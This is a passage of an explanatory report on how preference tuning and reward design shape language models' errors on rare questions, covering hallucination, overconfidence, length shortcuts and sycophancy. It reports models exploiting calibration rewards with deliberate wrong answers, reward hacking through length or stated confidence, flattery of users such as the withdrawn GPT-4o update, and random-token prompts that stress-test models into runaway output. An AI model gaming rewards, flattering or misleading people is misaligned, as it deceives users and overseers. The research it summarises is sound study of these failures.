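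The gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. In the original sorting test, a model could usually sort a list by first letters alone. When every word began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at decoding ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, except when the hidden messages were very ordinary sentences. Across all the cipher messages in the output test, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable texts to 92% for the most probable. It also used far more tokens on rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on common ones, even where the scores were nearly equal.

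The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview can't be credited to better ratings either, because OpenAI has described o1's training only in outline, and developers often teach such skills separately, as Wang and colleagues did with mathematics and programming. The result does show that further training can remove most of the sensitivity to rare tasks that remains from pretraining, at least on simple tasks.

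### Rare words and less-used languages

Some weaknesses are present before any preference tuning, so raters did not cause them. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models that have been pretrained but not preference-tuned. It uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and varies how common the words are. On one set of passive sentences, seven models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 80.4% of the time with common words but only 65.8% with the rarest. When the researchers asked six of the models directly whether a sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.2%.

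Rare words don't always make models less accurate. On sentences that test which verbs can take an object, the models' probabilities were about as accurate with the rarest words as with common ones, and more accurate with moderately rare ones. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how familiar a word is in a particular construction, and that models haven't simply lost the abstract rule. Very unusual words can also make it harder to judge whether a sentence is acceptable.

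Questions in less-used languages are rare in several ways. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85.5% of the questions in a large multiple-choice exam in English, 84.0% in Spanish and 62.0% in Telugu, an Indian language with about 80 million native speakers. Random guessing would score 25%. Telugu is scarce in both pretraining text and ratings, and OpenAI used machine translation for the questions, so some may have been harder to understand. The scores alone are not enough to determine which of these causes produced the gap.

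InstructGPT's tendency to reply in English to questions in other languages suggests one way ratings could help. A model may be able to answer in Telugu but not have learned that a question in Telugu calls for an answer in Telugu. Ratings of answers to ordinary Telugu questions could teach it that, and the lesson could carry over to rare ones. If a rare question requires a fact the model never learned, however, this carry-over won't supply it, and the model may guess.

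### Prompts that no user would write

LeCun's example of a prompt that breaks a tuned model was a string of random characters. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested similar prompts on a large scale in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. To make each 40-token prompt, their program draws a random point, converts it into 40 positions in the numerical space where a small language model represents tokens, and takes the token nearest to each position. The prompts are therefore artificial strings rather than rare questions from users.

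The researchers counted two kinds of misbehaviour, which were running on for at least 20,000 tokens and repeating the same phrases almost endlessly. Both can be too rare to measure by simple sampling. A method called sequential Monte Carlo makes it easier by working in stages. The program tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that give the longest answers. It makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer also exceeds the length reached by the top 100. If necessary, it then keeps the top tenth again and repeats the process. The estimated share of prompts that cause misbehaviour is

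0.1ᵏ × (share of the final group that misbehaves)

where k is the number of times the program has narrowed the group. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one narrowing was enough. The longest tenth of its answers had at least 3,706 tokens, and 13.1% of the next group reached 20,000, so the estimate is 0.1 × 13.1%, or 1.3%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 it took three narrowings.

The table gives some of the results for running on, using prompts built from the same small model.

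| Model | Estimated share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% |

Claude's figure needs adjusting because a safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts before the model could respond. Among the prompts that got through, the share was about 0.12%.

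Limited rating coverage poorly explains differences this large. Companies are unlikely to have paid raters to compare answers to any of these strings, yet one model gave a very long response every time and another did so about once in 800 tries. The differences more likely come from how developers train each model to reason. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's very long responses, hidden reasoning used up the entire allowance, so the user would have seen no answer. Some models described themselves as confused or repetitive and carried on anyway.

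Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Changing the small model used to build the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own tokens and 0.93% with those from the other model. The test also misses short nonsensical answers. The results support LeCun's point that strange strings can break tuned models, but a low score doesn't mean a model answers obscure questions well.

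### Reworded questions

Chollet complained that a patched answer holds only until someone changes the wording, names or numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models repeatedly on easy questions and close variants of them. The Google researchers started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They wrote new questions of similar kinds and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

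According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five got at least one correct answer in every family. Weaker models were much less reliable, and for one of the 18 the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 points.

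Companies had good reason to fix the embarrassing mistakes that people were sharing online. If they had fixed only those exact questions, models should have done much worse on new questions of the same kinds, so the high single-try scores are evidence against such narrow fixes. But nobody outside the companies knows whether they fixed the mistakes with ratings, other training or better image processing.

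The drop to 85.8% is weaker evidence for Chollet than it looks, because small error rates add up. If a model has a 3% chance of error on each try and the errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. Its answers could therefore be inconsistent even if it were just as accurate on the variants as on the original. With a narrow patch, the model would instead get the original right on every try and some variants wrong on every try. The overall consistency score doesn't distinguish between these two patterns.

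Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If that share applies to the five best models, fewer than 1% of their single-try answers were wrong for any other reason. The exam tests finished models, and misreading a picture is probably a different problem from failing to generalise from ratings of written answers. It also covers only easy, familiar subjects, so a model could pass it and still be unable to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject such as medieval charters.

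SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 written puzzles, includes many trick questions closer to Chollet's one about steel and feathers. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, though such a small sample leaves the exact human score uncertain. SimpleBench's makers once wrote on its site that these people had beaten every model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that statement out. Models now fall for such tricks less often than ChatGPT did when Chollet tried it.

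People also make mistakes when a small change to a familiar question reverses the answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with language models on everyday cause-and-effect problems in which changing one word changes the correct answer. Both did well on some versions and badly on others that seemed to need the same knowledge, and they tended to fail on similar ones. People who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so inattention and random guessing can't fully explain their errors. A model that fails on a reworded question may therefore have learned, as people do, habits that work on some questions and fail on others, without having memorized each answer.

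## Why are errors on rare questions stated with confidence?

When a model doesn't know an answer, it often makes one up instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

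An explanation has to cover both why the model lacks the answer and why it gives one anyway. If a person's birthday was missing from the pretraining text, raters didn't cause that gap, but their choices may have taught the model to answer despite it.

Confidence can mean the probability the network gives to an answer, the percentage the model states when asked how sure it is, or the assertiveness of its wording. These can differ. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. But if the model words all 50 answers as plain facts, a user can't tell which ones to doubt.

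### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. found in 2023 that models recalled facts that were rare in the pretraining text much less reliably than common ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes in its review of this work that the gap persisted in larger models. Researchers usually took the gap to mean that the networks had failed to store the rare facts.

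For the best recent models, this is mostly no longer the reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the missing name or date, typically about 100 words, and had the model continue it. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without that text. For instance, they might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

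The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how rare a fact is.

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model had stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts it recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Without reasoning, the model could therefore recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, its recall of rare facts would have risen only to 63%. Smaller models do have trouble storing facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model failed to store 85% of the facts, and one 27 times as large failed to store 23%.

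Part of the contrast between storage and recall comes from how Calderon and colleagues defined them. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but it counted as recalling the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly. If the questions were independent, accuracies of 96% and 89% on each question would be enough to produce the 84.6% and 63.3% in the table. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent subjects. Facts about a medieval charter that appears in one local archive's catalogue may not be stored at all.

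Still, later training doesn't have to teach a model facts it has already stored. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model must make errors on facts that appear only once in the training text. Their argument builds on Good–Turing estimation and concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from one another. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower, at 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with a million.

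This bound applies only if the model is calibrated in a narrow sense, roughly that it produces confident statements as often as its training text does. A model could escape the bound by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but pretraining discourages this because the model learns to give answers as often as the text does. The bound need not hold after later training, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. It therefore doesn't explain why hallucinations survive the later stages.

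### Confidence before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison with six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted the models' answers into ten groups by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps is the expected calibration error. If a model is 90% confident about 100 answers and gets 70 of them right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

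| Version (average of six models) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned, with a plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned, in the usual chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Tuning made every model more accurate and worse calibrated, but by very different amounts. In the chat format, the calibration error was 11 points for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and 42 points for Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The companies' tuning combined several methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. The questions came from a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which doesn't specifically test rare facts.

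The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how likely a given answer to a question was to be correct. The same answer was presented as the model's own in one version of the prompt and as the user's in the other. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average in the first version. Presenting the model's answers as the user's therefore improved calibration without any training.

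*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of this confidence inside the network. The researchers had two tuned models of about 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They selected the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high confidence scores, meaning that the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. They then compared the network's activity on the two versions of the prompt and found a small circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers.

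The circuit has 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of those in either network. Removing them eliminated about three quarters of the preference for high scores. Adjusting the ten most important components while the models stated their confidence cut the calibration error from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. The models' high stated confidence therefore depends on a part of the network that researchers can change without teaching it new facts. But the experiments used tuned models, so they don't show whether tuning created the circuit or strengthened an existing one.

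Newer models can be overconfident or underconfident. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers with the ages and sexes of their writers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time but stated an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but stated an average of 67%. Five of the six models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Three short texts are too few to show how common these mismatches are.

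### Learning to answer from other people's answers

One possible cause is supervised fine-tuning. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out an argument by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Suppose a person writes a training example that gives the year a small town received its charter. If the pretrained network has stored that year, training teaches it to use what it has stored. If it hasn't, training still makes the year more probable. The network may just memorise this one answer, which does no harm. But if it learns something more general, it learns to produce a plausible year whenever it is asked for one.

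The person who writes the example can't prevent this without knowing which facts the network has stored. The problem should be worse for rare facts, since the network is less likely to have stored them. It also arises when one model is trained on another's answers, as in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, because the two will have stored different facts. The model being trained may even learn to answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

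Schulman argues that reinforcement learning should do better because the model writes its own answers and made-up ones will usually score badly. But this works only if whoever scores the answers can tell which ones are made up. The model must also write "I don't know" at least occasionally, or training will have no such answer to reward. Goldberg suggests first using some examples to teach the model to abstain, and then giving a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a large penalty for wrong answers.

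The evidence for this argument is mixed. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. The later increase partly supports Schulman. But a reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised version made things up less often than both plain GPT-3 and the versions trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model.

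A later study by Xie and colleagues (2026), which Lee summarises, found that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence, while PPO, DPO and similar methods make models overconfident. This also counts against a simple version of the argument. Imitation can teach a model to answer when it doesn't know, but switching from imitation to rewards doesn't fix the problem by itself.

### Why raters prefer a confident answer

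Raters may reward confident errors because they fail to notice them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers mark errors in models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group give the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that, of the kinds of error marked, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less.

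In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The crowd workers did not see these instructions. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers for factual errors themselves. Compared with these checks, the crowd workers underestimated the share of answers containing an error by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for authoritative ones.

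The crowd workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Training a model on these judgements would penalise it for caution even when caution made its answers more accurate.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This doesn't prove that assertive wording caused the higher scores, because good answers may also tend to be assertive. The evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive is weaker still. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 was more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

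None of these tasks involved rare questions, but the effect should be larger on them because errors are harder to spot. Suppose raters compare a made-up answer with "I don't know" and prefer the made-up answer unless they notice that it is false. If they notice 90% of errors on common questions and 10% on rare ones, the made-up answer wins 10% of comparisons on common questions and 90% on rare ones.

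Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins 90% of the time has a score advantage of ln 9, or 2.2 points. With β = 0.5, tuning then multiplies the odds of the made-up answer by 81. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the tuned model would make something up 99% of the time on rare questions and 1% of the time on common ones.

A model might still state errors on rare questions with confidence even if raters never saw such questions. On common questions the model usually has the right answer, so raters will nearly always prefer that answer to "I don't know". A reward model that learns this preference but can't check facts may apply it to rare questions too. NVIDIA encouraged its raters to check claims on the web, which should make raters less likely to prefer a confident wrong answer.

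Reward models can also favour high confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) examined reward models used with PPO and found that they gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. A language model can raise its score from such a reward model by stating that it is 95% sure, without improving its answer.

The paper proposes two remedies. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it can learn that high confidence should go with good answers. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts each reward during tuning by comparing it with a running average of earlier ones. Both reduced calibration error and performed about as well as ordinary PPO. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from how developers train and use the reward model, and they can correct that part without buying ratings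 on rare questions.

### Why guessing pays

A model can learn to guess even if nobody ever mistakes a false answer for a true one. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing earns

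0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and abstaining is the better choice. More generally, if a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
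| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the first column, even a wild guess is worth making. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, which is one point when t is 50% and nine when t is 90%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its criteria may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false statements. Companies choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model say "I don't know" more often instead of guessing can appear to make the model worse.

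OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini were both tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini was slightly more accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that this accuracy ranking reversed once the instructions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

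They also told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But when it was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A fair scoring rule is therefore not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

As a simple check, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did. This raised every model's score under the stated penalties, but it lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would discourage a company from adopting the check.

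The experiment compared ways of testing finished models and didn't train any, so it can't show how much of their guessing comes from the pursuit of test scores. But the same arithmetic applies to training with verifiable rewards. If a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. Replacing raters with automatic checks removes the preference for assertive wording but leaves this incentive to guess in place.

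### Rewards for admitting doubt

Developers can change the reward to discourage guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model partial credit for saying "I don't know" during training with verifiable rewards. A moderate credit considerably reduced wrong answers with little loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the credit controlled how much accuracy the model lost in exchange for fewer errors.

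Another approach asks the model for an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and rewards both. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards encourage a model to report its confidence honestly. An obvious candidate is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the model has probability p of being right, the average penalty is lowest when c = p, so the score encourages honest reporting.

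However, using this penalty alone can make a model worse. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average if it reports its confidence honestly, but nothing if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models did exploit such rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

Adding one point for a correct answer removes the temptation. The reward is then

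1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

An honest model earns p² on average, or 0.36 in the example, while a deliberate error earns 0. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by answering as well as it can. Tan and colleagues show that this reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose. If we weight the score for each threshold t by 2(1 − t) and add up the weighted scores for all thresholds below the stated confidence, we get exactly this reward.

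A well-designed reward can still fail if the model hardly ever expresses doubt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before training with such a reward, three models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning therefore had few expressions of low confidence to reward. Training one of the models with the combined reward above reduced its calibration error, but the model got no better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

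This can happen because calibration is an average. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. The trained model came fairly close to this. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

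Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, the model produces 50 answers and a program checks them. If 30 are right, the success rate is 60%. The target confidence for a right answer is halfway between this rate and 100%, which is 80% here, and the target for a wrong answer is halfway between this rate and 0%, which is 30%. The researchers select the training examples so that low targets appear as often as high ones, and they train the model on the reasoning only when the answer is correct. With all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, the extra round improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed about the same.

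These methods need questions with known answers, but not a rater for each question. The model has to learn a general skill, which is to recognise when an answer is uncertain and say so. If this skill carries over to new subjects, a company could reduce confident errors about Kazakh inheritance law without collecting any data on it. Wang and colleagues' results on 16 tests only partly support this. The tests included general reasoning as well as the mathematics used in training, but a model that can tell when a proof has gone wrong may not notice that it has misremembered a date.

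### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics, including law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues drew the questions from academic and industry sources (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

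The firm's "hallucination rate" looks only at questions that a model failed to answer correctly. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum reasoning effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

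The 59% is the share of false answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, a model with a rate of 59% gives about 18 false answers to the remaining 30 questions, and a model with a rate of 4% gives about one. The rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, so a model that always declined to answer would score a perfect 0%.

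A model can do well overall and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the benchmark's highest accuracy, 79%, and its highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly and leave about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. That makes its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it doesn't answer correctly, roughly 57%. Users see few false answers mainly because it can answer so many questions correctly. The same tendency to guess would produce many more errors on subjects where it can answer far fewer.

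The spread from 4% to 59% is strong evidence that confident error is avoidable. All these companies train large networks to predict text, and no network can store every fact, yet some of their models decline to answer far more often than others. Size isn't the deciding factor, since Artificial Analysis gives a rate of only 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

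A cautious model may decline questions that it would have answered correctly, and the hallucination rate doesn't count these missed answers. A user who can easily check an answer may also prefer a guess. Companies may therefore have chosen different levels of caution, but they don't publish enough about their training to show whether ratings, automatic rewards or something else produced the differences.

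## Does the model learn what raters want, or cues that win ratings?

Besides correctness and assertive wording, raters may reward an answer's length, neat layout, friendliness or agreement with the user. A reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can predict ratings from any of these qualities. If it relies on the wrong one, tuning teaches the language model to produce that cue instead of the quality raters meant to reward.

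### What a shortcut is

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Since some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, recognising the hospital was enough to guess fairly well.

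Testing the network on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the token was just as informative there. More data may not help either, because even very large datasets usually contain many possible shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues note. To find a shortcut, researchers need examples that have either the cue or the intended quality, but not both.

Ratings allow similar shortcuts. When raters compare two answers about who built the Statue of Liberty, the correct one is often also longer and better organised. A reward model could learn to predict their choice by checking the sculptor's name or by measuring length, which is much easier to detect. Both rules would do well on pairs where the correct answer is also the longer one.

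### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this with three collections of preferences. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on a technical question site, and RLCD has preferences generated by a language model. For each collection, they fitted a reward model and tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it. They then repeated the tuning with a reward that ignored everything except length:

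reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens, and any answer of exactly that length received the full reward regardless of its content. The win rates below compare each model with the version before preference fine-tuning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
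| Average length before and after ordinary tuning, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untuned answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, training on 19,600 human comparisons produced a model only two points better than one trained with a one-line formula that rewarded length. The judges were simulated raters run on OpenAI's models, which may favour long answers. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers did much worse than tuning for length, although the picked answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the reference model discouraged padding, so the model had to write more descriptively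 to make its answers longer. Without the penalty, win rates on these two collections fell to 53% and 51%.

Raters chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues traced the large effect of this small imbalance to how the reward models learned. On most training pairs, a reward model's scores for the two answers stayed close together throughout training. The pairs on which it became confident were mostly ones where raters had preferred the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one.

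### Do raters reward agreement?

A model can also win approval by telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

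To see whether ratings encouraged this, they had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

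An answer should agree with the user when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's labels matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the claim more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

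| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or about other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Agreement there was most popular on invalid moral claims. Agreeing with such claims was a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment, a collection from paid annotators in five countries designed to capture diverse values. The collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so their instructions and choice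 of raters may explain only part of this gap.

If most users in a dataset are right, raters can correctly favor responses that agree with them. A reward model trained on those ratings may still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful.

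The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

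OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The update generally scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

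These ratings came from users. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question and have less reason to enjoy flattery. OpenAI hasn't published what went into its primary reward signal or how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, so we can't tell from this case how much flattery paid ratings would have caused. But it does show that people can approve of an answer in the moment and still be worse served by it.

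### More convincing without being more correct

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but a well-argued wrong answer is harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known solutions to test whether tuning makes such answers more common.

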